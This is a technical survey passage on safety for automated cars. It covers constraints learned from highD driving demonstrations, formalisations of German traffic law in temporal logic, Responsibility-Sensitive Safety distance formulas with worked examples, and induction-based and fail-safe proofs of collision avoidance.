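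Baert and colleagues object that the limits in the highway task are arbitrary. In some scenarios the ego car already breaks the limit at the start, so even the expert agent, which was trained on the true constraints, cannot bring the cost to zero. The violation rates in the table should therefore be compared with the expert's rate rather than zero.

Liu and colleagues' account of how they chose these limits supports much of the objection. They first tried speed limits of 30 and 35 m/s, which are closer to those in most countries, but many recorded cars start out faster than that. They also tried minimum distances of 40 and 60 metres. At highD's typical speed of about 30 m/s, 60 metres is the recommended two-second gap, but an agent given this limit learned to leave the road frequently to keep its distance. They settled on 20 metres because an agent could learn to keep that distance, so a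 method that recovered the limit perfectly would have learned to follow at two-thirds of a second, a third of the recommended gap.

Baert and colleagues report that their own method beat three others, including VICRL, by a large margin on the same task. They attribute this to how it handles chance. Ordinary maximum entropy assigns probabilities to whole trajectories, as if the driver also chose what the other cars did. Their method uses causal entropy, which models each action given only what the driver could have known at the time. This matters in traffic because much of what happens to a car depends on other drivers.

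### Why a mixture of safe drivers is safe

Human drivers differ in destination and patience, so a method that needs each driver's reward is hard to use on recordings of them. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) removes this requirement with CoCoRL, a method that assumes all demonstrators obeyed the same limits, whatever else they wanted. It also assumes that each cost is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights and limits.

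Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ be the feature expectations of two demonstrators, and let $w$ be the unknown weights of a cost with limit $\epsilon$. Both demonstrators are safe, so $w\cdot\mu_1\le\epsilon$ and $w\cdot\mu_2\le\epsilon$. A car that drives like the first on a share $\alpha$ of its trips and like the second on the rest has the expected cost

$$w\cdot\big(\alpha\mu_1+(1-\alpha)\mu_2\big)=\alpha\,w\cdot\mu_1+(1-\alpha)\,w\cdot\mu_2\le\epsilon .$$

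This holds for any weights, so nobody needs to know them. The same argument covers mixtures of any number of demonstrators. The feature expectations of these mixtures fill the convex hull of the demonstrators' feature expectations, which in two dimensions is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Any policy whose feature expectations lie in the hull is safe, even if it drives differently from every demonstrator. Each flat side of the hull gives a linear cost limit, so an ordinary constrained learning algorithm can search within the hull for the best policy under a new reward.

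Lindner and colleagues also prove that no larger set is guaranteed to be safe without further assumptions. This makes the method oddly cautious. For example, driving with a bigger gap than every demonstrator left falls outside the hull, because the demonstrations don't rule out a limit on holding up traffic.

The theorem applies only if the constraint costs are weighted sums of the chosen features. Suppose a car is stopped in the middle of a wide road, and half the demonstrators pass it on the left and half on the right. If the only feature is the average sideways position, a car that drives straight into the obstacle has the same feature expectation as the mixture of demonstrations, so it lies in the hull. A collision cost isn't a weighted sum of sideways positions, so the theorem doesn't apply. Adding a feature that counts collisions solves the problem, and Lindner and colleagues include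 one in their driving test, but the designer has to recognize that it is needed.

"Safe" here means that an average cost stays below a limit. If the unknown limit allows one crash per thousand drives, a policy that meets the guarantee may crash that often. The basic theorem also assumes that the demonstrators' feature expectations are known exactly, but in practice they are estimated from a sample of drives. For estimated expectations, Lindner and colleagues prove a weaker result, in which the cost may exceed its limit by a small tolerance. With ten features, five constraints, 200 demonstrators, a discount factor of 0.99 and 95% confidence, their bound requires about 5,000 drives from each demonstrator to keep the excess below 1% of the largest possible cost. highD falls far short of this because it records each vehicle only once, usually for less than fifteen seconds.

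A learned reward cannot always replace a learned constraint. Lindner and colleagues prove that in some constrained problems, every reward that IRL could return has an optimal policy that breaks the limits. They also show that a single penalty may not be able to replace a constraint shared by two demonstrators with different rewards. The truck scenes make this plausible, because a penalty that keeps a patient driver out of the short gap won't stop a more hurried one.

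The driving test used the simulator highway-env, with a four-way intersection instead of a highway. The demonstrations came from simulated drivers who had different goals but respected the same limits, such as those on speed and distance. CoCoRL's policies stayed safe throughout and earned high rewards once it had about 200 demonstrations. They also stayed safe when the task changed from turning to going straight, and when aggressive drivers replaced the defensive ones from training. Policies from IRL mostly avoided crashes but broke the speed and distance limits.

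The optimiser sometimes found no policy inside the hull, particularly when there were few demonstrations. CoCoRL then used a default controller that stops before the intersection and waits. This is safe at an intersection, but stopping in a highway lane creates a new danger.

### Rules that a person can read

CoCoRL's hull is hard to inspect when there are many features. In *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*, Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023) use the human drivers in highD to learn constraints that an engineer can read. They describe each moment of driving by ten numbers: the speed along and across the road, the distances to the nearest cars ahead and behind in three lanes, and the distances to the two road edges. A one-class decision tree, which needs only examples of acceptable behaviour, then finds ranges where the data are dense. It splits the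 data along one feature, splits each part along another, and ends with a set of boxes that contain most of the driving, and the constraints forbid everything outside them.

The boundaries of the boxes translate directly into rules. A learning agent then trains with a cost of 1 for each violation, and the method deletes rules that the agent hardly ever breaks, because a rule against something unrewarding probably isn't a real constraint. Learning the rules requires neither the drivers' rewards nor a simulator, though training the agent does need one.

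Among the rules that survived for highD are these:

- The speed along the road must be between 20.67 and 47.47 m/s (74 and 171 km/h).
- The nearest cars ahead and behind in the same lane must be at least 18.83 metres away.
- The sideways speed must stay below about 0.95 m/s.

These rules are readable, so their faults are easy to find. The first forbids the car to slow down for a traffic jam, because highD contains little slow traffic. The second puts the ego car in violation whenever another car tailgates it, and requires the same distance at every speed. Baert and colleagues themselves question another rule, which makes the car leave the right-hand lane when the lane to its left is empty for a long way. An engineer can delete or correct such rules, which would be much harder with a neural network.

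During training on the highD scenarios, agents with the learned rules left the road and collided less often than ordinary reinforcement learning agents. They also did better than agents whose hand-designed reward penalised both kinds of accident. This is encouraging, since none of the rules refers to collisions. But in connecting their method to the theorem behind CoCoRL, Baert and colleagues wrongly claim that a union of boxes is convex. In their own example, two boxes form an L around a forbidden corner, and the point halfway between the allowed points (0.2, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.8) lies in that corner. CoCoRL's guarantee therefore doesn't apply to the trees.

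### Learned limits inside planners and value estimates

A learned constraint can also go straight into a trajectory planner. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIVE*, score each transition from one moment to the next by how human it looks:

$$p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t)\propto e^{-\phi(s_t,s_{t+1})},$$

where $\phi$ is a learned cost that is never negative. A transition is acceptable if $\phi$ is at most 0.05. A planner then minimises travel time, say, subject to this learned limit and to handwritten limits on speed, acceleration and the gap to the car ahead. Geng and colleagues trained the system on recordings of urban intersections and tested it without retraining on more than 1,000 highD trajectories.

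Their main result is that none of the planned motion violated the learned constraint, which is the system's own estimate of how humans drive. In the same highD test, the system's violation rates were 4.58% for the collision constraint and 3.62% for the speed limit. On the first set of intersection recordings, all three comparison methods also had a 0.00% violation rate on the learned constraint, so this measure does little to distinguish good planners from bad ones.

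The training formula as printed also has a problem. It treats the normalising term of the probability as a constant, so training only has to make $\phi$ small on human transitions. A function that is zero everywhere would do this perfectly, and no trajectory could violate that constraint. The constraint maps that Geng and colleagues plot do pick out obstacles, so their program presumably does more than the formula. Still, a violation rate of zero is informative only if there is evidence that the constraint rejects bad driving.

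Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, don't try to recover a constraint. They object to methods that multiply the safety estimates of all the steps in a drive. If each of 100 steps has an estimate of 0.99, the product is 0.37, and a single estimate near zero brings the whole product near zero, so an agent that has strayed into unfamiliar territory gains nothing by returning.

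The SafeQIL algorithm estimates the value of each action, which is the total reward the agent can expect after taking it. A classifier estimates how much a state resembles the demonstrations. The agent earns the normal reward in familiar states, including when it returns to them, and mostly receives a penalty in unfamiliar ones. The algorithm also pushes the value of an action in an unfamiliar state below the value at a matched demonstrated state, so that the agent doesn't take a risky shortcut because it overestimates the reward.

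SafeQIL learns without examples of unsafe behaviour. Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded 40 violation-free human demonstrations for each of four simulated robot tasks, none of which involves road traffic. Compared with an agent that ignored safety, SafeQIL reduced the cost of violations by 30 to 92%. In the navigation task, the cost fell from 49 to 34, while VICRL's cost was 63. In a task with a boundary to respect, VICRL did better, with a cost of 5 against SafeQIL's 29. No learned policy matched the demonstrators' cost of zero in any task. The humans also earned more reward than SafeQIL in three of the four tasks, so its remaining violations were not a trade-off for better performance.

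### Agreement with drivers and freedom from collisions

A car that satisfies a learned constraint resembles its demonstrators in the chosen features. If its assumptions hold, CoCoRL can guarantee this resemblance and therefore that average costs stay within the demonstrators' limits. The other methods approximate the resemblance. Whether the car can avoid a collision depends instead on how hard each car can brake and how quickly the ego car responds.

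The minimum distance from the decision tree is 18.83 metres. If the ego car follows another car at that distance, with both travelling at 120 km/h and both braking at 8 m/s², the ego car must start braking within 0.56 seconds of the leader to avoid a crash. If a heavy load or worn tyres limit the ego car to 6 m/s², it needs 93 metres to stop while the leader needs only 69, so it hits the leader even if it responds instantly.

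Drivers in highD who followed this closely avoided a collision because the car ahead didn't brake hard while the drone was filming. More recordings of the same kind would give a better estimate of the gap drivers keep, but not of the gap they would need in an emergency. The emergency gap has to be calculated from speed, braking and response time, using a rule written by people.

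## Writing traffic rules as formal constraints

In Germany, a driver who follows another vehicle must keep "a sufficient distance", enough to stop safely even if that vehicle suddenly slows down or stops. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, take this duty from the German road traffic regulations, the Straßenverkehrsordnung (StVO). The duty also appears in the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, the treaty that the StVO spells out for Germany. Neither text gives the distance in metres for ordinary cars. A court can still judge after the fact whether a gap was sufficient, but a planner can't apply the rule without a numerical distance.

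### From a legal duty to a distance

An influential way to calculate a safe following distance comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas for safe distances and for how cars must respond when a distance is no longer safe. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) developed RSS at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They assume the worst case within stated limits. The leader brakes as hard as the limits allow, while the ego car accelerates for its full response time and then brakes at a rate it can always reach.

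During the response time $\rho$, the ego car travels $v_r\rho+\tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2$, where $v_r$ is its initial speed and $a$ is the greatest acceleration it might apply. Its speed is then $v_r+a\rho$. A car that brakes at a constant rate $b$ from speed $v$ stops after $v/b$ seconds and averages $v/2$ on the way, so it covers $v^2/2b$. The ego car's braking distance at its guaranteed braking $b_{\min}$ is therefore $(v_r+a\rho)^2/2b_{\min}$. The leader also moves forward while it brakes. From speed $v_f$, at its hardest braking $b_{\max}$, it covers $v_f^2/2b_{\max}$, and the ego car can use that space. The safe distance is

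$$d_{\min}=v_r\rho+\frac{1}{2}a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}},$$

or zero if this is negative.

Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The ego car may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² during its 1-second response time, then brakes at 6 m/s² or more. The leader can brake at up to 8 m/s². In the worst case, the ego car covers 31 metres before it brakes, reaches 32 m/s and needs another 85.3 metres to stop. The leader stops in 56.3 metres, so the safe distance is 31 + 85.3 − 56.3, or about 60 metres. About 11 of those metres are due to the ego car's possible acceleration.

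A two-second gap at 30 m/s is also 60 metres, but this match is a coincidence. The table compares the two rules at other speeds, with the same response time, acceleration and braking.

| Ego car | Leader | RSS distance | Two-second gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 20 m/s | 36 m | 40 m |
| 30 m/s | 30 m/s | 60 m | 60 m |
| 40 m/s | 40 m/s | 88 m | 80 m |
| 30 m/s | 22 m/s (a truck at 80 km/h) | 85 m | 60 m |
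| 30 m/s | stationary | 116 m | 60 m |

The two-second rule does not depend on the leader's speed, so the gap it requires is much too short for a car closing in on a truck or the end of a traffic jam.

The RSS formula compares only where the two cars stop. This is enough if the ego car brakes less hard than the leader, because once the leader is the slower car it stays slower, so the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped. If the ego car brakes harder, the cars can collide earlier. For example, take an ego car at 30 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s², and a leader 10 metres ahead at 20 m/s that brakes at 4 m/s². If both start braking at once, their stopping distances imply that the ego car stops about 4 metres behind the leader. But it would hit the leader after 1.4 seconds, while both are still moving. The initial gap must be more than 12.5 metres to avoid this collision.

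Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff (2016), in *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules*, include this case in their formalisation of the Vienna Convention's duty to keep a safe distance. Most of the earlier formulas they reviewed omit it because those formulas assume that all vehicles brake equally well. They proved that their checker approves a gap exactly when no collision follows in the model. They wrote the proof in Isabelle, a theorem prover that accepts a proof only if every step follows from definitions and earlier results.

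### Lateral distance, proper response and blame

Cars in neighbouring lanes often drive side by side, where the longitudinal distance between them is zero. RSS therefore treats a situation as dangerous only if the lateral (sideways) distance is unsafe as well. In the worst case for lateral distance, both cars accelerate towards each other during the response time and then brake sideways until neither is drifting. A car that starts with sideways speed $u$ towards the other covers

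$$D(u)=\frac{u+u'}{2}\,\rho+\frac{u'^2}{2b_{\text{lat}}},\qquad u'=u+\rho\, a_{\text{lat}},$$

where $a_{\text{lat}}$ and $b_{\text{lat}}$ are the assumed sideways acceleration and braking. If neither car is moving away, the safe lateral distance is $D(u_1)+D(u_2)$ plus a small margin.

With a response time of 1 second, sideways acceleration of 0.2 m/s² and sideways braking of 0.8 m/s², a car changing lane at 1 m/s needs 2 metres of lateral space, and a neighbour keeping to its lane needs 0.1 metres. But two cars, each 2 metres wide and centred in adjacent 3.66-metre lanes, are only 1.66 metres apart. The lateral distance is therefore unsafe as soon as the first car moves across at this speed, so that car may change lane only where the longitudinal distance is safe.

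The proper response depends on which distance became unsafe last. If the ego car is following a leader and the gap falls below $d_{\min}$, it must brake at no less than its guaranteed rate, starting within the response time and continuing until the gap is safe again. If two cars are side by side and one drifts towards the other, both must stop any sideways movement that brings them closer. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that if all cars on a multi-lane road respond this way, they never collide.

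An RSS controller computes the proper response to each nearby car separately and then applies the strictest limit on acceleration. This works only because the rules never conflict. If RSS also required a car to speed up when another approached quickly from behind, that rule could conflict with the requirement to brake for the car in front.

When a collision happens, RSS holds the car that failed to respond properly responsible. Suppose a car cuts in 30 metres in front of the ego car, with both travelling at 30 m/s. Before the cut-in, the longitudinal distance was already below the safe distance of 60 metres, so only the lateral distance kept the situation safe. The other car therefore had to stop moving sideways, and it is to blame if the ego car runs into it. The ego car must still try to avoid the collision if it can do so without causing another.

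RSS guarantees that a compliant car will never cause a collision, but not that it will never be in one. Its occupants may be hurt just as badly when someone else is at fault. For example, a car stopped at the end of a traffic jam can do nothing about a truck that fails to brake behind it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car with others on all sides can't protect itself from them, and that any car will end up surrounded like this on a highway with more than two lanes.

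The guarantee also depends on how RSS defines fault, which differs from German law in places. Under RSS, a leader may brake at up to 8 m/s² for no reason, and the follower is responsible for keeping enough distance. The StVO restricts when a driver may brake hard, so a leader could comply with RSS and still break German law. A leader that brakes at 9 m/s² when the gap is already unsafe has failed to respond properly under RSS, but the StVO requires the follower to allow for a sudden stop. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these parameters. If the leader's braking had no upper limit, every car would have to treat the one ahead as a stationary obstacle and stay 116 metres behind it at 30 m/s, which would disrupt normal traffic.

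### A lane-change rule in temporal logic

Many traffic rules concern the order or timing of events, which a distance formula can't express. Researchers usually write these rules in a temporal logic, a formal language for describing when statements are true. Linear temporal logic (LTL) combines simple statements, such as "the ego car is overtaking", using "and", "or", "not" and "if … then". It adds operators for time, including $G$ (always), $F$ (at some point in the future) and $U$ (until).

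Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017), in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, applied LTL to the German rules on overtaking. One of these rules forbids a driver to endanger anyone behind when moving to the left lane. The team writes it as

$$G\,(\text{begin-overtaking}\rightarrow\text{sd-rear}).$$

This means that, at all times, if the ego car is moving out to overtake, it is at a safe distance from the car behind it in the lane it is entering. Rizaldi and colleagues call this first step codification. In the second step, concretisation, they give each term an exact meaning. "Begin-overtaking" is true from the moment the car touches the lane marking until it is completely in the next lane. "Sd-rear" is true if the gap passes a test for safe distance that now includes a response time.

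The rule determines whether the ego car may pull out from behind the truck. The ego car is travelling at 80 km/h, and the car in the left lane is 60 metres behind it at 120 km/h. Using the response time of 1 second and braking of 8 m/s² that the team's numerical example assumes for every car, the faster car needs a gap of 72 metres. Pulling out would make the formula false, so the ego car must stay in its lane. With a gap of 80 metres it could pull out, even though the driver behind would have to slow down. This fits the team's legal analysis, which found that a driver may make others slow down if they can do so safely.

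An "if … then" formula is true whenever its "if" part is false, so a car that never overtakes always satisfies a rule that begins "if the car overtakes".

Another German rule requires a driver who has overtaken to return to the right lane as soon as possible. Rizaldi and colleagues formalized this as a requirement that the car start to merge exactly when it is safe to return. They tested the formula on a simulated drive in which a car at 16.7 m/s overtook one at 11.1 m/s. The drive obeyed the other two overtaking rules but broke this one. It satisfied a weaker version that required only that the car merge at a safe moment.

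The stricter formula is questionable because a car that followed it would start to move back with its rear bumper barely past the other car. The overtaken car is much slower, so a gap of 1.4 metres already passes the safe-distance test if the faster car keeps its speed. Esterle and colleagues also chose the weaker version, which forbids returning too early but sets no deadline.

LTL records only the order of events. Metric temporal logic adds time limits, so a rule can require a car to stop within five seconds. Signal temporal logic adds measured quantities, and it can also express how well a car complies. Mehdipour and colleagues give the speed limit as an example:

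$$G_{[0,T]}\,\big(v(t)<v_{\max}\big),$$

which means that the speed stays below the limit from the start of the drive to time $T$. A car that never exceeds 28 m/s where the limit is 30 complies with a margin of 2 m/s. A planner can use this margin to compare two plans that both obey the rule, or two that both break it.

### How often recorded drivers break the formal rules

Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020), in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, formalised a broader set of rules for German highways in metric temporal logic. They drew on the StVO, the Vienna Convention, court decisions and advice from lawyers. They checked the rules on more than 2,500 vehicles, nearly all from highD, each recorded for several seconds. The table gives the main results.

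| Rule | Condition in the test | Vehicles that complied |
|---|---|---|
| Safe distance | Calculated from speed, braking and a response time of 0.3 s; 3 s to recover after another car cuts in | 62.9% |
| No unnecessary braking | No braking harder than 2 m/s² without a reason in the traffic ahead | 94.9% |
| Speed limit | Limits for the road, the type of vehicle and the visible distance | 77.9% |
| Do not impede traffic | Less than 15 m/s below the permitted or suggested speed, unless a slow vehicle is ahead | 99.8% |
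| No passing on the right | Exceptions for slow traffic, ramps and separated lanes | 99.2% |
| All rules tested | | 36.6% |

Every vehicle complied with the rules against stopping, turning round or reversing, and with the rule on leaving a lane for emergency vehicles, but the recordings contained none of the situations for which the team wrote these rules.

The low figure for safe distance is surprising because the test was lenient. It assumed that the ego car brakes at 10 m/s² and other vehicles at 10.5 m/s². At 30 m/s, two cars then need only 11 metres between them, less than a fifth of the 60 metres calculated above. The required distance is larger when the car behind is faster. A car at 120 km/h behind a truck at 80 km/h needs 42 metres, and drivers about to overtake often come closer. The formula also counts a car crossing a lane marking as being in both lanes, so the car can break the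 rule while it is already steering around a truck. Some of the violations may therefore be ordinary overtaking rather than tailgating.

The individual violation rates add up to 65.3%, only slightly more than the 63.4% of vehicles that broke at least one rule, so few vehicles can have both exceeded the speed limit and followed too closely. One possible reason is that the test limits trucks to 80 km/h. Trucks in highD typically travel at about that speed, so many of the speeding vehicles may be trucks that were only slightly too fast.

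Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff had found far better compliance on US Highway 101, where their 2016 checker classed 99.74% of 3.9 million NGSIM data points as safe. However, they assumed that the ego car reacts instantly, so two cars with the same speed and brakes pass the test at any distance, even one metre. The two studies also count violations differently. If a driver follows too closely for one second out of ten, Maierhofer and colleagues count that driver as breaking the rule, while Rizaldi and colleagues count nine-tenths of the data points from the same drive as safe.

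In *Encoding and monitoring responsibility sensitive safety rules*, Hekmatnejad, Yaghoubi and colleagues (2019) wrote the RSS rules in signal temporal logic and checked selected CommonRoad traffic against them. They found few violations, but limited this result to the vehicle parameters and response times they chose. Such figures depend heavily on the assumed braking and response time, so readers can learn little about human driving from them unless those values are also given.

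A formal rule can also test a planned manoeuvre before the car carries it out. *Verifying the Safety of Lane Change Maneuvers of Self-driving Vehicles* (Pek, Zahn and Althoff, 2017) checks planned lane changes against rules from the Vienna Convention. To decide whether a gap is large enough, the method uses reachable sets, which contain all the positions the cars could occupy under assumed limits. The paper includes traffic rules because earlier safety methods did not consider who would be liable for a collision.

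### Choices the law leaves open

Formalising a traffic code means replacing vague words with exact conditions. The StVO, for example, allows a driver to overtake only at a "substantially higher" speed than the other vehicle. Esterle and colleagues found court rulings that set the minimum difference for trucks at 10 km/h. They found no figure for cars, so they used 10 km/h for cars too. Under this rule, a car must travel at 90 km/h or more to overtake a truck travelling at 80 km/h.

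The StVO also forbids driving so slowly "without good reason" that the car impedes other traffic. In Maierhofer and colleagues' formula, a slow vehicle ahead is a good reason, but engine trouble is not. Poor visibility also counts, because it lowers the speed against which they compare the car's. Where there is no speed limit, they use a suggested speed of 132 km/h and accept anything above 78 km/h. Esterle and colleagues cite another approach, which compares the car's speed with the average of the vehicles around it. A car at 85 km/h among others at 130 km/h satisfies the first formula but could violate the second, depending on the permitted difference.

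Formalizing exceptions requires similar choices. Esterle and colleagues write each rule as a premise and a conclusion, then add "and no exception applies" to the premise. One exception to the rule against passing on the right is dense traffic, but the StVO doesn't define how dense it must be. Esterle and colleagues call traffic dense if a certain number of vehicles are within a certain distance of the ego car. Maierhofer and colleagues use speed instead. In their version, a car may pass another on the right if at least three vehicles ahead of the other car in its lane are travelling at 60 km/h or less and the difference in speed is below 20 km/h.

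Some exceptions are not written in the law. The StVO requires a sufficient distance only "as a rule", without listing the cases in which a shorter one is acceptable. Maierhofer and colleagues had to add an exception for when another car cuts in, because otherwise the driver behind would break the law through someone else's action. They give that driver three seconds to restore the distance.

No proof can establish that a formula means the same as the law. Maierhofer and colleagues therefore write each rule in precise ordinary language before translating it into logic, so that lawyers can check it. Rizaldi and colleagues worked with legal scholars from the University of Würzburg. Esterle and colleagues found mistakes in their definitions when they applied the rules to a public dataset of recorded traffic.

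### Conflicting rules and different countries

Even exact rules can contradict one another. When a lane ends, the StVO tells drivers in the continuing lane to let the others merge alternately. It also gives traffic on the main carriageway priority over joining traffic. Esterle and colleagues point out that the code doesn't make the first rule an exception to the second. Where both apply, each driver must yield to the other, so two automated cars that follow the text literally could both wait. Courts often split the blame when such a merge ends in a collision.

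Other conflicts between rules appear only in the formulas. Suppose the ego car is in the right lane with nobody ahead, and a car beside it in the left lane suddenly brakes at 5 m/s². If the ego car keeps its speed, it violates the rule against passing on the right. If it brakes just as hard, it violates Maierhofer and colleagues' rule against unnecessary braking, because its own lane is clear. If both rules are hard constraints, the ego car has no permitted action.

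The conflict doesn't arise where passing on the right is legal, as it is on multi-lane highways in California. Mehdipour and colleagues note that rules can differ even between localities in the same country. Maierhofer and colleagues make a rule against passing on the right, but *Safe and Personalizable Logical Guidance for Trajectory Planning of Autonomous Driving* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) treats avoiding it as a soft preference. A passenger who dislikes passing on the right can have the planner subtract a point from any plan that includes it.

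These differences also affect learned objectives. An objective learned from NGSIM's Californian drivers is unlikely to include a penalty for passing on the right, so a car that used it in Germany would need the constraint to obey the law. A harder problem to notice is that an objective learned from highD's German drivers may include such a penalty, which would remain after an engineer removed the constraint for use in California.

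Researchers usually resolve conflicts between rules by ranking them. The planner first finds the plans that best satisfy the most important rule, then keeps those that best satisfy the second, and so on. Unlike with weighted penalties, no gain on a lower rule can make up for breaking a higher one. Suppose the ranking is to avoid collisions, then to avoid unnecessary hard braking, then to avoid passing on the right. When the car on the left brakes, the second rule limits the ego car's braking to 2 m/s². The ego car still passes on the right, but with the smallest difference in speed that this limit allows.

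The ranking also affects what a proof can guarantee. If the safe-distance rule ranks below another rule, the planner may break it to satisfy the higher one. A proof that assumes the car always keeps a safe distance then no longer applies. To rely on such a proof, engineers have to put the rules it uses at the top of the ranking and make sure the car can always obey all of them at once.

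## Proving safety with no time limit

A collision check that covers only a few seconds can miss an inevitable collision with a moving car as well as with stationary traffic. Suppose the ego car is 15 metres behind a leader and both are travelling at 30 m/s. The leader brakes at 8 m/s², and the ego car immediately brakes at 6 m/s², the hardest it can manage. Until the leader stops, the gap after $t$ seconds is $15-t^2$ metres. The cars are still 6 metres apart after 3 seconds, so a planner that checks three seconds ahead finds no collision. When the leader stops after 3.75 seconds, the gap is just under a metre and the ego car is still moving at 7.5 m/s. It hits the leader at about 3.9 seconds, travelling at 24 km/h.

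Whether a collision is inevitable also depends on the other drivers, because this crash happens only if the leader keeps braking. Zhang and Fisac (2021), in *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception*, model such an encounter as a pursuit game. Their "capture basin" contains every combination of states from which the other car can force a collision, whatever the ego car does. If the ego car can't leave its lane, the 15-metre state is in the basin, since the leader can force a crash by braking to a stop. To be safe whatever the leader does, the ego car has to stay out of the basin.

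### Induction for a car that brakes in its lane

A proof by induction covers a drive of any length by examining a single decision. It needs a set of states with three properties:

1. The drive starts in the set.
2. In every state of the set the car has at least one permitted action, and every permitted action keeps it in the set until the next decision.
3. The set contains no collision.

The car is then in the set at the first decision, and therefore at every later one. A set with the second property is called invariant.

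For a car following another, a suitable set comes from the same stopping distances as the safe-distance formula. Let $d$ be the gap, $v_r$ and $v_f$ the speeds of the ego car and the leader, $b_{\min}$ the ego car's guaranteed braking and $b_{\max}$ the leader's hardest braking. The margin

$$m=d-\frac{v_r^2}{2b_{\min}}+\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

is the gap that would remain if both cars now braked to a stop at those rates. In the example it is 15 − 75 + 56.25, or −3.75 metres. The proposed set contains all states in which both $d$ and $m$ are above zero, so it contains no collision. It remains to show that the car can't leave it.

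If $a_r$ and $a_f$ are the two cars' accelerations, the margin changes at the rate

$$\dot m=v_f-v_r-\frac{v_r a_r}{b_{\min}}+\frac{v_f a_f}{b_{\max}}.$$

The leader can't brake harder than $b_{\max}$, so the last term is never below $-v_f$, and at worst it cancels the first. This leaves

$$\dot m\ \ge\ -v_r\left(1+\frac{a_r}{b_{\min}}\right).$$

When the ego car brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder, the bracket is zero or negative, so the margin can't shrink, whatever the leader does. Braking this hard is therefore always permitted.

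Any gentler action can use up some of the margin. If the ego car decides every $T$ seconds and holds its acceleration in between, the margin falls by at most

$$\left(1+\frac{a_r}{b_{\min}}\right)\left(v_rT+\tfrac{1}{2}a_rT^2\right)$$

before the next decision. The controller permits the action only if the present margin is larger than this. At 30 m/s with a decision every 0.1 seconds, holding speed can cost 3 metres, and accelerating at 2 m/s² can cost 4. The table applies the rule to two cars at 30 m/s.

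| Gap | Margin | Permitted actions |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m | −3.75 m | None that guarantees safety |
| 20 m | 1.25 m | Brake |
| 22 m | 3.25 m | Brake, hold speed |
| 25 m | 6.25 m | Brake, hold speed, accelerate at 2 m/s² |

The gap also has to stay above zero. If the cars touched while the margin was still positive, then $d=0$ and the leader's stopping distance would be longer than the ego car's. If the leader can brake at least as hard as the ego car, this is possible only if the leader is faster. But then the gap would have been growing just before the cars touched, which is a contradiction. This completes the induction.

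The last step fails if the ego car has better brakes than the leader. In the earlier example of such a car behind a slower leader, the cars collide even though the margin is positive, at 3.75 metres. A proof for that case needs a stricter set.

The ego car uses the learned objective to choose among the permitted actions. At a gap of 22 metres, for example, it would hold its speed if the objective penalised braking. If the leader then braked hard for a tenth of a second, the margin would drop to about 0.25 metres and the ego car would have to brake at the next decision. Prebet and colleagues prove their single-lane theorem with an argument of this kind, and a theorem prover checked the steps.

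### A fallback manoeuvre that ends in a safe state

The margin formula covers one leader and one lane. When the ego car can also steer and other cars can change lanes, a formula for the whole set of safe states is much harder to find. Fail-safe planning avoids this problem by proving safety only for the car's current state. Christian Pek, Matthias Althoff and colleagues developed it for road traffic, notably in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020).

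In *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*, Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018) set out the induction. The car starts in a safe state with a verified fail-safe trajectory, such as braking to a stop in its lane. At each planning step, the planner looks for a new trajectory made up of a short intended part, which lasts until the next step, and a fail-safe part that follows it. If the whole trajectory avoids every position that other vehicles could reach, the car drives the intended part and keeps the new fail-safe part in reserve. If the planner finds no such trajectory, the car drives the fail-safe part from the previous step. The car is therefore always on a verified trajectory.

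This method rejects the 15-metre state. On the fail-safe trajectory, the ego car stops 75 metres ahead, but the leader could stop 71.25 metres ahead. The three-second check missed the collision because it ended before the ego car had stopped.

Checking a plan over a finite time is enough to prove safety with no time limit, provided the check lasts until the car reaches a state in which it can safely remain. *Safe Trajectory Synthesis for Autonomous Driving in Unforeseen Environments* (Kousik, Vaskov and colleagues, 2017) proves this for stationary obstacles. The theorem requires the check to cover the time needed to plan plus the time needed to stop. The sensors must cover the distance the car could travel in that time plus one further planning period. A car at 30 m/s that brakes at 6 m/s² stops in 5 seconds. If planning takes half a second, the check must cover 5.5 seconds and the sensors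 must detect obstacles up to 180 metres away. Slower planning requires a longer sensor range, which rises to 270 metres if planning takes 2 seconds.

Because other vehicles move, the verifier uses their reachable sets. Orzechowski and colleagues combine two limits on these sets. The first limits acceleration. If a vehicle can accelerate at up to 10 m/s² in any direction, it will be within 5 metres of its constant-velocity position after one second and within 45 metres after three seconds. The second assumes the vehicle stays in its lane and below a maximum speed, such as 110% of the speed limit. Where the sensors' view of a relevant lane ends, the method assumes there is a hidden vehicle with a range of possible positions, directions and speeds.

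These sets grow quickly, which can make the car too cautious. Da (2022), in *Comprehensive Reactive Safety*, gives the example of a fast automated car passing a slow one in the next lane. Within a few seconds, the slow car's reachable set fills both lanes. If the planner must avoid the whole set, the fast car has to brake and stay behind, although the slow car could never block both lanes at once.

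Fail-safe planning reduces this problem because each step requires only a safe escape manoeuvre. The ego car can approach a truck in the next lane from behind, since it could brake if the truck moved over. Once the car is alongside, no manoeuvre avoids every position that the truck could physically reach. To permit the pass, the verifier has to assume that the truck won't move into an occupied lane, so the proof covers only traffic that follows this rule.

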